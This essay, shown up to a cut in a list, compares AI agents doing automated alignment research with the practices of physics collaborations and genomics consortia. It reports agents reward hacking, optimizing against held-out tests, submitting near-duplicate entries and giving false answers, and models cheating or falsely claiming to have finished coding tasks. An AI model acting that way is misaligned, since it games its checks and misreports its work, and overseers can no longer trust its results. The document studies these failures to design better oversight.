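# Lessons from large scientific collaborations for organizing AI-automated alignment research

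## How AI agents do alignment research, and why compare them with large collaborations

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. A researcher would have an idea, train a model, run some tests and write up the result for colleagues to criticize. AI agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own with tools such as code and search, can now do most of this work. An agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments is called an automated alignment researcher.

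Such agents produce results faster than people can check them, which raises the problem of how to trust a result when no single person can verify all the work behind it. Scientists in some older fields know this problem well. High-energy physicists handle it through collaborations in which thousands of people run one detector and publish under common rules. Genomics has similar groups, usually called consortia. Whether their practices would suit AI agents depends first on what the agents do and how their work can go wrong.

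### Weak-to-strong supervision

The best-documented case of automated alignment research concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate their answers and then training the models toward the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. But a model much more capable than its raters might write a million lines of code that none of them can follow, and their ratings would then be a poor guide. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem before such models exist by using a small, weak model in place of the human to teach a larger, stronger one.

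The procedure has three steps. The researchers train the small model on correct answers to some task and measure its accuracy, the weak performance. The small model then labels new examples, mistakes included, and the large model learns from those labels; its accuracy afterwards is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for what the large model could do with perfect teaching. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, is the share of the distance between the weak performance and the ceiling that the large model covers in spite of its poor teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as

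PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of cases right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

A student model can outperform its teacher because a large model has often learned what a task requires before being trained on it, so the teacher's labels only have to bring that knowledge out. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% after adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much worse at predicting which chat answers people prefer. They warned that the analogy to humans supervising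 stronger models is imperfect, because a small model's errors may not resemble human errors. GPT-4 had also already read a great deal of human-level text, so human-level ability may be easier to bring out than abilities that no human has.

### Nine agents and one number

This problem is attractive for automation because progress on it can be measured by a single number, the PGR. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked on the problem. Each agent had an isolated computing environment, a forum for sharing findings with the other eight, a common store of code, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was an open model with four billion. The task was to predict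 which of two chat answers people prefer, and the researchers removed the correct labels from everything the agents could open.

Two of the human authors had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 cumulative agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the odder methods, with a PGR of 0.75, checked whether training examples that the strong model represents similarly inside itself had received the same weak label, then trained only on the half of the data that scored best on this and a few similar tests. How the humans set up the team also mattered a lot. Agents that each started from a different, deliberately vague direction improved quickly. Without those starting points, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*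 (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that even then they reached almost triple the human baseline. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing made the agents worse.

The 0.97 should be interpreted with caution, in part because the two humans tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data partly served as practice data. Some agents engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure, though the researchers disqualified the hacked entries they detected. The methods' results on data not used in the search are a better guide. The top method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still about double the human baseline on that task. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics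 and made performance worse on coding.

The hardest test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective one, but according to the full report it was a method that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they elicited the larger model's own judgements was too crude. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit the structure of the particular data and models they were found on.

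### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up from August 2026, moved from one research puzzle to ten faults that deployed models show. These included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and privacy violations. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method, write it up, submit the code to a monitoring model for approval, train for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any benchmark data.

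The score resembles the PGR. For each of three to five public benchmarks, the researchers computed what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent cannot score well by improving only on the easiest one. For each failure, the researchers also held out one more benchmark from the agents. They used it to check whether improvements were real and to choose which of the leading methods to test further.

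Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains also mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to elicit bad behaviour from another.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method won on all seven, passing the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans submitted once and could not iterate, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of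 the gap and the humans 20%, but those figures compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Against the best human proposal, the agents' advantage was 20%. Perhaps more telling, 30 runs in which an agent started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which it chose its own. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the humans $150.

The study also required that a method leave the model's general abilities intact, but the check was loose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in an appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the ability to follow instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method still passed, because the check used only a few hundred test questions and could not detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The title of the paper version omits "reliably"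 and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

A final experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent's roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimizing directly for the Petri audit, which the main study had held out as a test, and the result covers only the ten failures.

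### Errors that nobody catches

Both studies picked problems whose results could be scored. Much of alignment research has no such score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see the danger in that part of the research. They assume that no agent is "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, which sets aside the worry that an AI might sabotage the research. They argue that the research could still go badly wrong.

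Alignment research must eventually support an overall safety assessment, in which people use many studies to judge how likely an AI system is to be safe. Researchers cannot test this by releasing the system and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe, so they measure proxies, such as how honest it is in tests, and judge how much these measures reveal. They must also judge how far the studies depend on one another, since studies that share a mistaken assumption can all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. The research will therefore contain errors that no reviewer notices, and the assessment may be convincing but wrong.

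Human research has such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of agents should be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. The errors people can spot tend to disappear in training, and the ones that remain are concentrated where reviewers do not look.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test. A reviewer who is used to human slips may not think to check for that.
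- Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods are likely to share errors as well.
- Agents produce a great deal of research, so an assessment may rest on a body of evidence too large for anyone to trace how its parts depend on each other.
- The solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that humans cannot follow at all.

The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. It is well established that agents misreport their work. The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and the April study found agents' work manageable to check so far. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' ideas and spent far less time verifying them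 than they would have needed to think of them. They too expect this to change if developers train agents on outcomes alone.

### Is alignment research a normal science?

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" fields, people check whether a clear measure improves. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experts tend to reach agreement because they can keep correcting their views with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have little to go on except thinking and arguing, and humans have a much weaker record.

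Carlsmith places much of alignment research in the middle group. When researchers train a model on insecure code and find that it becomes malicious in other ways, others can vary the experiment and test or refute the result. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter every part of the system they study and rerun experiments at computer speed. If people can evaluate this kind of work, they can automate it with some confidence and then use the automated labour to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

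Bowkis and colleagues reply that science has succeeded more through repeated correction than through good judgement at any one moment. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, and dropped it only after experiments and then relativity theory undermined it. That mistake did little harm. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error, so alignment researchers can't safely learn from failure in the same way. Carlsmith concedes much of this, noting that developers can start over after a failed training run, but that after a flawed safety assessment "you might not get to 'try again'".

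The disagreement is only about how much of the risk lies in the step from single experiments, where feedback is plentiful, to the final judgement, where there is almost no feedback. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes choosing what to measure as conceptual work, even though experimenters do it every day and often find it the hardest part of their job. That fits the two Anthropic studies, in which humans chose the PGR and the ten sets of benchmarks, and the agents then raised the scores. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for raising scores, but it does not extend to choosing the measures or deciding what high scores imply about a system nobody has deployed yet.

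### Collaborations and consortia

Physicists searching for a new particle cannot look up the answer either. They have to decide whether to believe a result based on how people produced it, and they have built elaborate institutions to do this.

CMS, the Compact Muon Solenoid, is one of the general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The CMS Collaboration, which built and runs it, has more than 6,000 members, including engineers, technicians and students, from 286 institutes in over 60 countries. CMS is often described as having about 3,000 scientists, a figure that counts only its physicists. In October 2022 it had 3,394 physicists, of whom 1,228 were doctoral students, and a typical physics paper was signed by about 2,100 people.

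Most of those signatories did not work on the analysis itself. They built a component, calibrated it, wrote software or sat through shifts in the control room, and the result would be wrong if enough of them had done their part badly. No outsider can repeat the measurement in their own laboratory. So CMS has a written constitution that sets out its structure and the rights and duties of its institutes, and the agencies that fund those institutes sign memoranda to uphold it. The CMS Collaboration describes an exchange in which a full member institute pays toward running and upgrading the detector and supplies labour in proportion to its number of doctorate-level authors, and in return its scientists may sign every paper. Major decisions go to a vote of the Collaboration Board, where each institute with at least three paying physicists has an equal say. Members may pursue the physics they like,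 but a result must pass several stages of internal review before it appears under the collaboration's name.

A genomics consortium pools data more than hardware. The public effort to read the human genome, which ran from 1990 to 2003, divided the DNA among about twenty centres in six countries. Their pieces had to fit into one sequence that thousands of biologists would use without rechecking. A careless centre would have put errors in everyone's reference copy, so the centres needed a common standard of accuracy. Many later consortia combine DNA and health records from dozens of studies, because the effect of one genetic variant on a disease is usually too small for a single study to detect. Unless all the studies define the disease and process the DNA in the same way, researchers can mistake a difference between laboratories for a biological one.

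Proposals to organize AI safety like a large scientific collaboration predate the agents' recent results. "Big science" is a term from 1961 for research that needs large shared resources, and several writers have called for a big science of AI safety, or for a "CERN for AI". They argue that the field lacks common infrastructure and an agreed goal. Some add that scientists should set the agenda, since a government project modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb could settle on too narrow an aim. These proposals are mostly about pooling money, computers and talent. For research that agents carry out, the rules a collaboration uses to decide whether a result is fit to release may be more useful.

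### How a group of agents differs

Those rules developed among people, and groups of agents differ from groups of people in ways that affect nearly all the rules.

The agents may share weights, as the nine in the April study did. Those nine drifted toward the same few ideas, and in August 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique. Both findings suggest that copies of a model can be very alike. The physicists of CMS, by contrast, trained under different teachers in dozens of countries, so when two of them check the same analysis, there is a fair chance that one will see what the other missed. Human researchers also follow fashions in the literature. The range of ideas that agents explored in August had no visible relationship to their scores, but a score would not reveal a blind spot that all the copies share.

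AI agents are also easy to copy. A new physicist takes years to train, whereas a company can start another thousand agents if it has the chips. This undermines any procedure that depends on the number of participants. Giving each institute an equal vote makes sense at CMS because institutes are hard to create and have interests of their own, while a vote among copies mostly reflects who paid for the computing. But easy copying also makes some labor-intensive safeguards practical, such as running an entire analysis a second time.

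AI agents also work quickly. The August agents produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper, far more than any person could inspect by rerunning them. If colleagues had to spend weeks reading each draft, the review would either delay nearly all of this work or become a formality.

Finally, agents have no careers or reputations. Carlsmith points out that people usually judge research partly by what they know of the author, including evidence that the author is honestly trying to get it right. A CMS physicist who cuts corners may lose standing with colleagues they have to face again next year, and an institute that neglects its duties risks its place in the collaboration. An agent in the August study began each round of work in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried. It had no standing to lose, but it also had no career reason to hide a failed experiment.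 Wen and colleagues note that agents record their dead ends by default, which human scientists seldom do. The pressure on an agent comes from its training instead, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, that pressure favours work that looks correct to the people who review it.

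## Setting shared standards and opening the data before work begins

Researchers who cannot fully check each other's work can still agree beforehand on what counts as a finished result and who may see the underlying data. Geneticists have done this for about thirty years. It worked very well for sequencing the human genome, but less well for establishing which parts of it matter.

### The Bermuda standards

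No machine in the 1990s could read a chromosome from end to end, so the centres of the Human Genome Project copied long stretches of human DNA, called clones, in bacteria. They broke the clones into fragments, read the fragments, and used software to join the reads into one sequence of DNA's four letters, or bases. Errors could enter at every step, and centres might disagree about what counted as a finished clone.

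Scientists and funders met in Bermuda in 1996 and 1997 to agree on standards for human genome sequencing. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, they agreed that most finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases. Centres were to check each assembly by cutting the DNA with at least two enzymes and comparing the lengths of the pieces with those predicted from the sequence. They were responsible for closing any gaps they left, and had to report each gap's size and explain why it was still open. They also had to explain how they calculated error rates and keep all their raw reads retrievable. Finished and unfinished sequence went into separate databases. Anyone who marked a gene on the sequence had to indicate whether the evidence was an experiment or a computer prediction.

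The rules specified what each centre had to produce but left it largely free to choose its methods. The same approach may suit AI agents, since the agents in Anthropic's April study did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

The meetings also dealt with duplicated effort. A centre could reserve a region of the genome for at most a year, and could reserve only up to about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year. This stopped centres from reserving more than they could sequence.

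### Releasing data every day

Biologists traditionally shared their data when they published a paper. In 1991 the two American agencies behind the Human Genome Project began asking researchers to release data within six months. From April 1997 one of the agencies, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), asked its large sequencing centres to release every assembled piece of 2,000 bases or more within 24 hours.

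*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to biologists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*. They shared unpublished maps and sequences with one another to catch errors and coordinate their work, and two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the practice to the human genome. Open release also had a political purpose. It kept the large centres from gaining privileged access to the sequence and addressed the worry that gene patents would slow research.

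Some leading scientists in the project objected that premature release would harm the quality of the data and mislead people who built on it. Keeping finished and unfinished sequence in separate databases partly addressed this objection, because users could tell which kind they had. Others worried about credit, so outsiders could use the released data for any purpose except publishing the first analysis of a whole genome (Genome Biology, 2003).

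The data-sharing rules held largely because the American National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had policies on publicly funded research that conflicted with the rules, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project. An AI company that pays for its own agents has no outside funder to hold it to such rules.

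### Did the centres meet the standard?

For years, most of the evidence that the centres met the standard came from the centres themselves. They relied on error estimates from their software and on comparisons between overlapping clones. Independent checks had covered fewer than 5 million of more than 2.8 billion finished bases, or less than 0.2%. NHGRI therefore commissioned a larger check from a group at Stanford, and *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, 2004) reports the results.

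They selected 200 clones from seven centres and analysed 197 of them, about 34 million bases. Three large centres supplied clones from a six-month period and four smaller ones from a 17-month period. The team sampled each month in proportion to the number of clones each centre finished, so the results reflected the centre's ordinary output. For every clone, they prepared and read a new set of fragments, combined the new reads with the centre's original data, and did more laboratory work to resolve difficult spots. They then compared the result, their "gold standard", with the sequence the centre submitted. They counted a difference as an error only if the centre's own data supported the correct reading, because a clone can mutate as the bacteria grow.

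All seven centres met the standard. The team found one wrong base in about 54,000, more than five times better than required, and 59 clones had no errors. The rate ranged from one in 25,420 at the worst centre to one in 154,479 at the best. Schmutz and colleagues weighted the centres by how much of the genome each contributed and estimated fewer than one error per 100,000 bases.

These averages don't include a rarer and more serious kind of error. In 12 of the 197 clones, the centre had deleted, inserted or wrongly joined a stretch of at least 50 bases. Thirteen clones missed the target of one error in 10,000, 12 of them because of such an error. The centres could have recognized most of these errors as possible problems from their own data. The standard for single bases was numerical, but each centre had largely decided for itself when a difficult region was complete. Schmutz and colleagues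 attribute most of the serious errors to these differing thresholds. The best predictor of quality was which centre had done the work.

The assessment also had limits. It sampled work from 2001 and 2002, so it missed the earliest clones, which probably had more errors. The full laboratory check covered centres that produced 55% of the genome. Another 39% came from the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute in Britain and from a partnership that included the Stanford group. These two exchanged 38 clones and reassembled each other's existing data without any new sequencing. They found one error in 651,000 bases, but this method can miss errors that new sequencing would detect, so the figure is not comparable with the others. Nobody sampled the remaining 6%, which came from many small contributors.

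For alignment research, rerunning an agent's analysis on the agent's own data resembles the lighter check. Training a new model and collecting new test results resembles the full check, and agents can do this in far less time than the Stanford laboratory needed for its full check. Schmutz and colleagues recommended that future projects sample finished work throughout production and send the results back to the centres, so that people can find faults in a method while they are still using it.

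### Eighteen genes for depression

A second laboratory can check a DNA sequence by reading the same piece of DNA again. Checking whether a gene contributes to depression is much harder, and for a long time geneticists had no adequate standard of evidence for such claims.

In the 1990s, geneticists could afford to measure only a few genetic variants, so they tested "candidate genes" they had some biological reason to suspect. Many researchers thought that the brain chemical serotonin played a part in depression. A variant near the serotonin transporter gene was common and easy to measure, and it became the favourite candidate. Early studies linked it to depression, but later ones often failed to find the link. Some researchers then looked for more complicated effects. A 2003 paper reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with one version of the variant,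 and by 2018 other papers had cited it more than 8,000 times. Other researchers turned to different variants in the same genes, and thousands of studies followed.

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) explains why so many candidate-gene studies could be wrong. The strongest single variant in a later study of about 480,000 people changed the odds of depression by roughly 4%. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, even at the lenient significance threshold then in use. A review of 103 candidate-gene studies from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345, yet 65% of the studies reported positive results. Of the studies that tested an effect for the first time, 96% were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts, and the replications that found nothing had larger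 samples than those that succeeded. Studies too small to detect real effects were producing chance results, and the positive results were more likely to be published.

Border and colleagues then tested the 18 genes that had appeared in at least ten studies of depression, using data on 621,214 people. They registered their analysis plan beforehand. To make any support for the old hypotheses easier to find, they tried several definitions of depression, several kinds of hardship, and a threshold that corrected only for the number of variants. Of the 16 specific variants they tested, one had an effect that passed the threshold, on one measure of depression, but a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect such a small effect reliably. No variant changed the effect of hardship. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes. One of them, a dopamine receptor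 gene, was associated with depression in one of the two large datasets but not in the other.

The same data showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66, so the measures could detect a real effect. This counters the argument by defenders of candidate genes that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues also simulated much worse data, in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records. Even then, a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for the old studies to detect.

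Most of these researchers followed the accepted practice of their field, and a reviewer could have read any one of their papers and found little wrong with it. The problem was the field's standard of evidence. Agents could quickly repeat this history if each ran small, noisy tests and reported only the ones that worked.

### The genome-wide threshold

Cheap chips that measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once later let geneticists scan the whole genome without first guessing which genes mattered. The usual significance threshold of 0.05 is useless for such a scan. A result passes it if chance alone would produce one at least as strong at most 5% of the time, so a scan of a million variants that have no effect would produce about 50,000 false positives.

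The remedy is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. People carry more than a million common variants, but they inherit neighbouring variants together, so a scan of people with European ancestry amounts to roughly a million independent tests. This gives

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

At this threshold, a scan in which no variant has any effect has at most about a 5% chance of producing even one false positive. The same figure became the convention across studies, so a team can't lower the bar by announcing afterwards that it was interested in only a few genes. (The counting becomes harder when researchers also choose among many ways of analysing their data.)

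By the standard formula for sample size, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ multiplies the number of people needed by about five. Detecting the strongest depression variant would take about 170,000 people instead of 34,100, and weaker variants would take more. No single clinic can recruit that many people, so clinics need to work together in consortia.

Geneticists also came to require that a new association hold up in a separate sample. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest results from one consortium's scan and looked for them in other people. Three replicated. They had expected between two and seven because, given the size of the second sample, the typical chance of detecting each effect was only 14%. A failed replication is weak evidence against a finding unless the second study was large enough to detect it.

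An alignment threshold would likewise have to account for how many methods all the agents had tried, including unreported ones. It would also need a minimum test size, because a check as small as the one on general abilities in Anthropic's August study can miss a large drop. Passing such a small test is weak evidence of safety, just as a null result from 345 people would be weak evidence that a gene has no effect.

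### ENCODE and the 80% claim

NHGRI launched the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, in 2003 to find all the functional parts of the human genome. Its main results came out in 2012, after 442 scientists had applied 24 kinds of experiment to 147 types of cell, according to National Geographic's *ENCODE*. The consortium's laboratories followed shared guidelines and processed each kind of data uniformly. They also used a statistic called the irreproducible discovery rate to find the point below which signals no longer agreed between repeats of an experiment.

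*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) also defined its central term, functional element, as a segment of DNA that encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". Such a signature might be a protein attached to the DNA or a chemical mark on the histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. By this definition, the consortium assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Many news reports took this to mean that "junk DNA", the large part of the genome that many biologists believed did nothing useful, did not exist.

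The same paper contained much lower figures for stricter kinds of evidence. They appear below with the share of the genome that natural selection seems to preserve. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range for that share from evolutionary studies.

| Evidence required | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the measured biochemical events, in at least one cell type | 80.4% |
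| The same, without RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| DNA that is open to proteins, or has one bound to it | 19.4% |
| The short sites where proteins appear to touch the DNA | 8.5% |
| Preservation by natural selection | 3–15% |

The critics thought that the consortium had measured activity and called it function. *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues, 2013) argues that if 80% of the genome is functional and selection preserves less than 10%, then at least 70% of the genome must keep its function with nothing to preserve it. Mutations would gradually destroy such a function, because individuals who lost it would have as many offspring as anyone else. A later paper, *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, distinguishes what a piece of DNA does from why it exists, because DNA can have effects that are not its function.

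Sean Eddy, who had helped plan ENCODE, shared the objection. He told Scientific American, in *Friction over Function*, that the genome looked more like "a glorious mess" than a perfect machine. Models of evolution imply that at least 85 to 90% of the genome cannot be critical to human health, because people accumulate so many random mutations that they would not survive if most did serious harm.

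*Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (White, 2013) describes a more direct experiment, in which White's team compared random DNA with DNA from regions where proteins bind. They concluded that most DNA will look functional at the biochemical level, because the nucleus of a cell is chemically active. If random sequences also pass a test for function, passing it is weak evidence of function.

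The evolutionary measure also has weaknesses. Mattick and Dinger (2013) argued in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* that it is partly circular. Biologists decide whether selection has preserved a sequence by comparing it with DNA they assume is useless. Much of that DNA was left behind by transposons, which are sequences that copy themselves around the genome. If some of it is useful after all, the method will underestimate how much other DNA is useful.

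In 2014, consortium members Kellis, Wold and colleagues replied in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* that there is no universal definition of function. Geneticists alter a sequence and look for a change in the organism, evolutionary biologists look for signs of selection, and biochemists look for molecular activity. Each approach has limits. One stretch of DNA near the haemoglobin genes helps to switch on a gene even though evolution has hardly preserved it, while a protein called GATA1 attaches to many places where it seems to have no effect. Kellis and colleagues conceded that biochemical signatures are not "definitive proof of function on their own", and that the share of the genome these signatures cover depends heavily on how weak a signal one accepts. For one major class of RNA, about 70% of the coverage came from molecules present at less than roughly one copy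 per cell. They considered ENCODE's public maps far more important than any estimate of the percentage of the genome that is functional.

The critics were right about the 80% figure, but the maps were as valuable as the consortium said. Eddy (2013) largely agrees in *The ENCODE project*, which blames the project's publicity for one misleading story and the angriest critics for another. The consortium's own wording suggests how the dispute might have gone differently. A year before the main paper, *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* accurately described the planned catalogue as one of "candidate" functional elements. By 2020, the definition in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* required an activity to have a mechanistic role in regulating genes. The argument continues. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) still has to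 distinguish activity from function, and it assumes DNA is junk until evidence shows otherwise.

ENCODE's shared methods, repeatable signals and published definition did not prevent the mistake, because the error was in inferring from the measurements that the DNA was "functional". Alignment researchers make a similar inference when they treat a benchmark score as the property it is meant to measure. A model's score on a deception benchmark may rise because the model has become more honest, or because training has taught it to recognize that kind of question. Repeating the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, since the score would be reproducible in both cases.

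### What an alignment programme would fix beforehand

A programme would start by defining its terms. It might define deception, for example, as an attempt to make a person believe something that the model represents as false. It would then list the tests used as proxies for deception and describe what each one misses. Agents would report a change in a named score, and a claim about honesty would require a separate judgement based on several kinds of evidence. The programme could reasonably call a method that has improved only a score a "candidate mitigation". Where a result depends on a cut-off, agents would report it at several cut-offs, as in the table above.

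Researchers would also need to check the tests against known answers. They can train one model to have a particular fault and an otherwise similar model to lack it. A test that misses the fault in the first model is too weak, and a test that finds it in the second has produced a false positive, like an experiment in which random DNA looks functional. A test that fails on either model should not serve as a standard. Passing is not proof that a test works in general, because a test that detects a deliberately installed fault may still miss one that arose by itself.

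In the April study, agents quickly found weaknesses in the benchmarks. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was usually correct, so they could label answers without doing what the task was meant to study. On coding problems, they sorted the solutions by which model had probably written them and learned which groups tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had designed the datasets to resist such tricks but had not predicted any of the ones they found. The usual safeguard, testing on somewhat different data from the same field, did not expose these methods because that data contained the same patterns. Limiting submissions helped only when agents could submit answers around ten times in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets and then testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

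A standard for agents will therefore need regular revision, but people may be tempted to change the rules when they dislike a result. The programme could number and date each version of a benchmark and require every result to be labelled with the version used. When a new version closes a loophole, agents can rerun earlier methods on it, whereas few laboratories could afford to repeat their earlier experiments.

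### Keeping the logs and reading them

Agents record their dead ends by default, so their logs could prevent the selective publishing that misled the depression researchers, as long as the logs survive. Wen and colleagues kept their important logs outside the agents' environments so that no agent could erase them by accident. They expect such logs to spare later researchers from repeating the same failures and to serve as training data for future agents.

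Sharing also helped the agents during the study, much as daily release had helped the genome centres. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of giving each agent access to the others' findings, and copying all the findings into every agent's workspace worked best. Agents that had to query a remote database searched by keyword and missed results they would not have known to look for. This comparison comes from development runs, not a full experiment. Open sharing also makes it easier for agents to copy one another, so some should work without access if their results are to count as independent.

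The logs are of little use if nobody can understand them. In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, ran groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result, and the agents could see one another's scores on a leaderboard. As a run went on, the agents' descriptions of their work grew harder to follow, until even the titles were strings of private abbreviations.

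In one run, the score rose steadily and the human researcher thought all the agents had done useful work. The team then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were trying to do, while another model rated how well their aims and behaviour matched the researcher's intention. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had been optimizing directly against the held-out test. A third had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping that one would score high by chance. In a different run, the researcher had dismissed all the work as worthless, but the team used the same method and found periods of real research.

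Both researchers had access to the complete record and still misjudged the run. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run tend to ask an AI to search the logs for whatever confirms it. Agents can also give false answers when questioned, and the team advises against relying too much on questioning them. These were a handful of runs at one organization, but larger studies, such as Anthropic's in August, leave even more to read.

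The Bermuda rules suggest part of a solution. Centres archived all their raw reads, but most users needed only the sequence, a label showing whether it was finished, and an estimate of its error. An agent's raw log could likewise come with a short provenance record listing the model version, code and data behind a result and the people who approved it. The record should also include the number of earlier attempts and each use of a held-out test. Software outside the agent's control would have to write it. With such a record, a reviewer could have spotted the near-duplicate submissions from the count, without reading the agent's account of them.

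Counts do not explain an idea, though. One proposal is to have an agent submit written instructions for its method and to score only what a second agent builds from them. The first agent would then have to write clearly enough for the second to follow. But a copy of the first agent may understand abbreviations that no person would, so some of the instructions should also go to a human or a different model.

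## Fixing the method before the answer is visible

Shared standards still leave researchers with many choices, such as which data to discard, how to correct for faults in the instruments and when to stop looking for mistakes. If they can see the answer while making those choices, they may drift toward the ones that give the answer they want. Physicists guard against this by blinding, which means hiding the data or number that would reveal the answer until they have settled the method.

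Even honest researchers can introduce this bias. In a typical case from *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, a physicist extracts a result and compares it with accepted theory. If the two disagree, the physicist looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Every fix may be correct, but the search stops once the result looks right, so a bug that pushes the result toward the theory is likely to go unnoticed.

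### Opening the box

Suppose physicists want to know whether a kaon, an unstable particle, ever decays into a muon and an electron. They know in advance what combined mass and sideways momentum such a pair would have. A blind search then goes as follows:

1. They hide all the events in that region, called the signal region. They usually hide a somewhat larger area, so that they can still choose the exact borders without bias.
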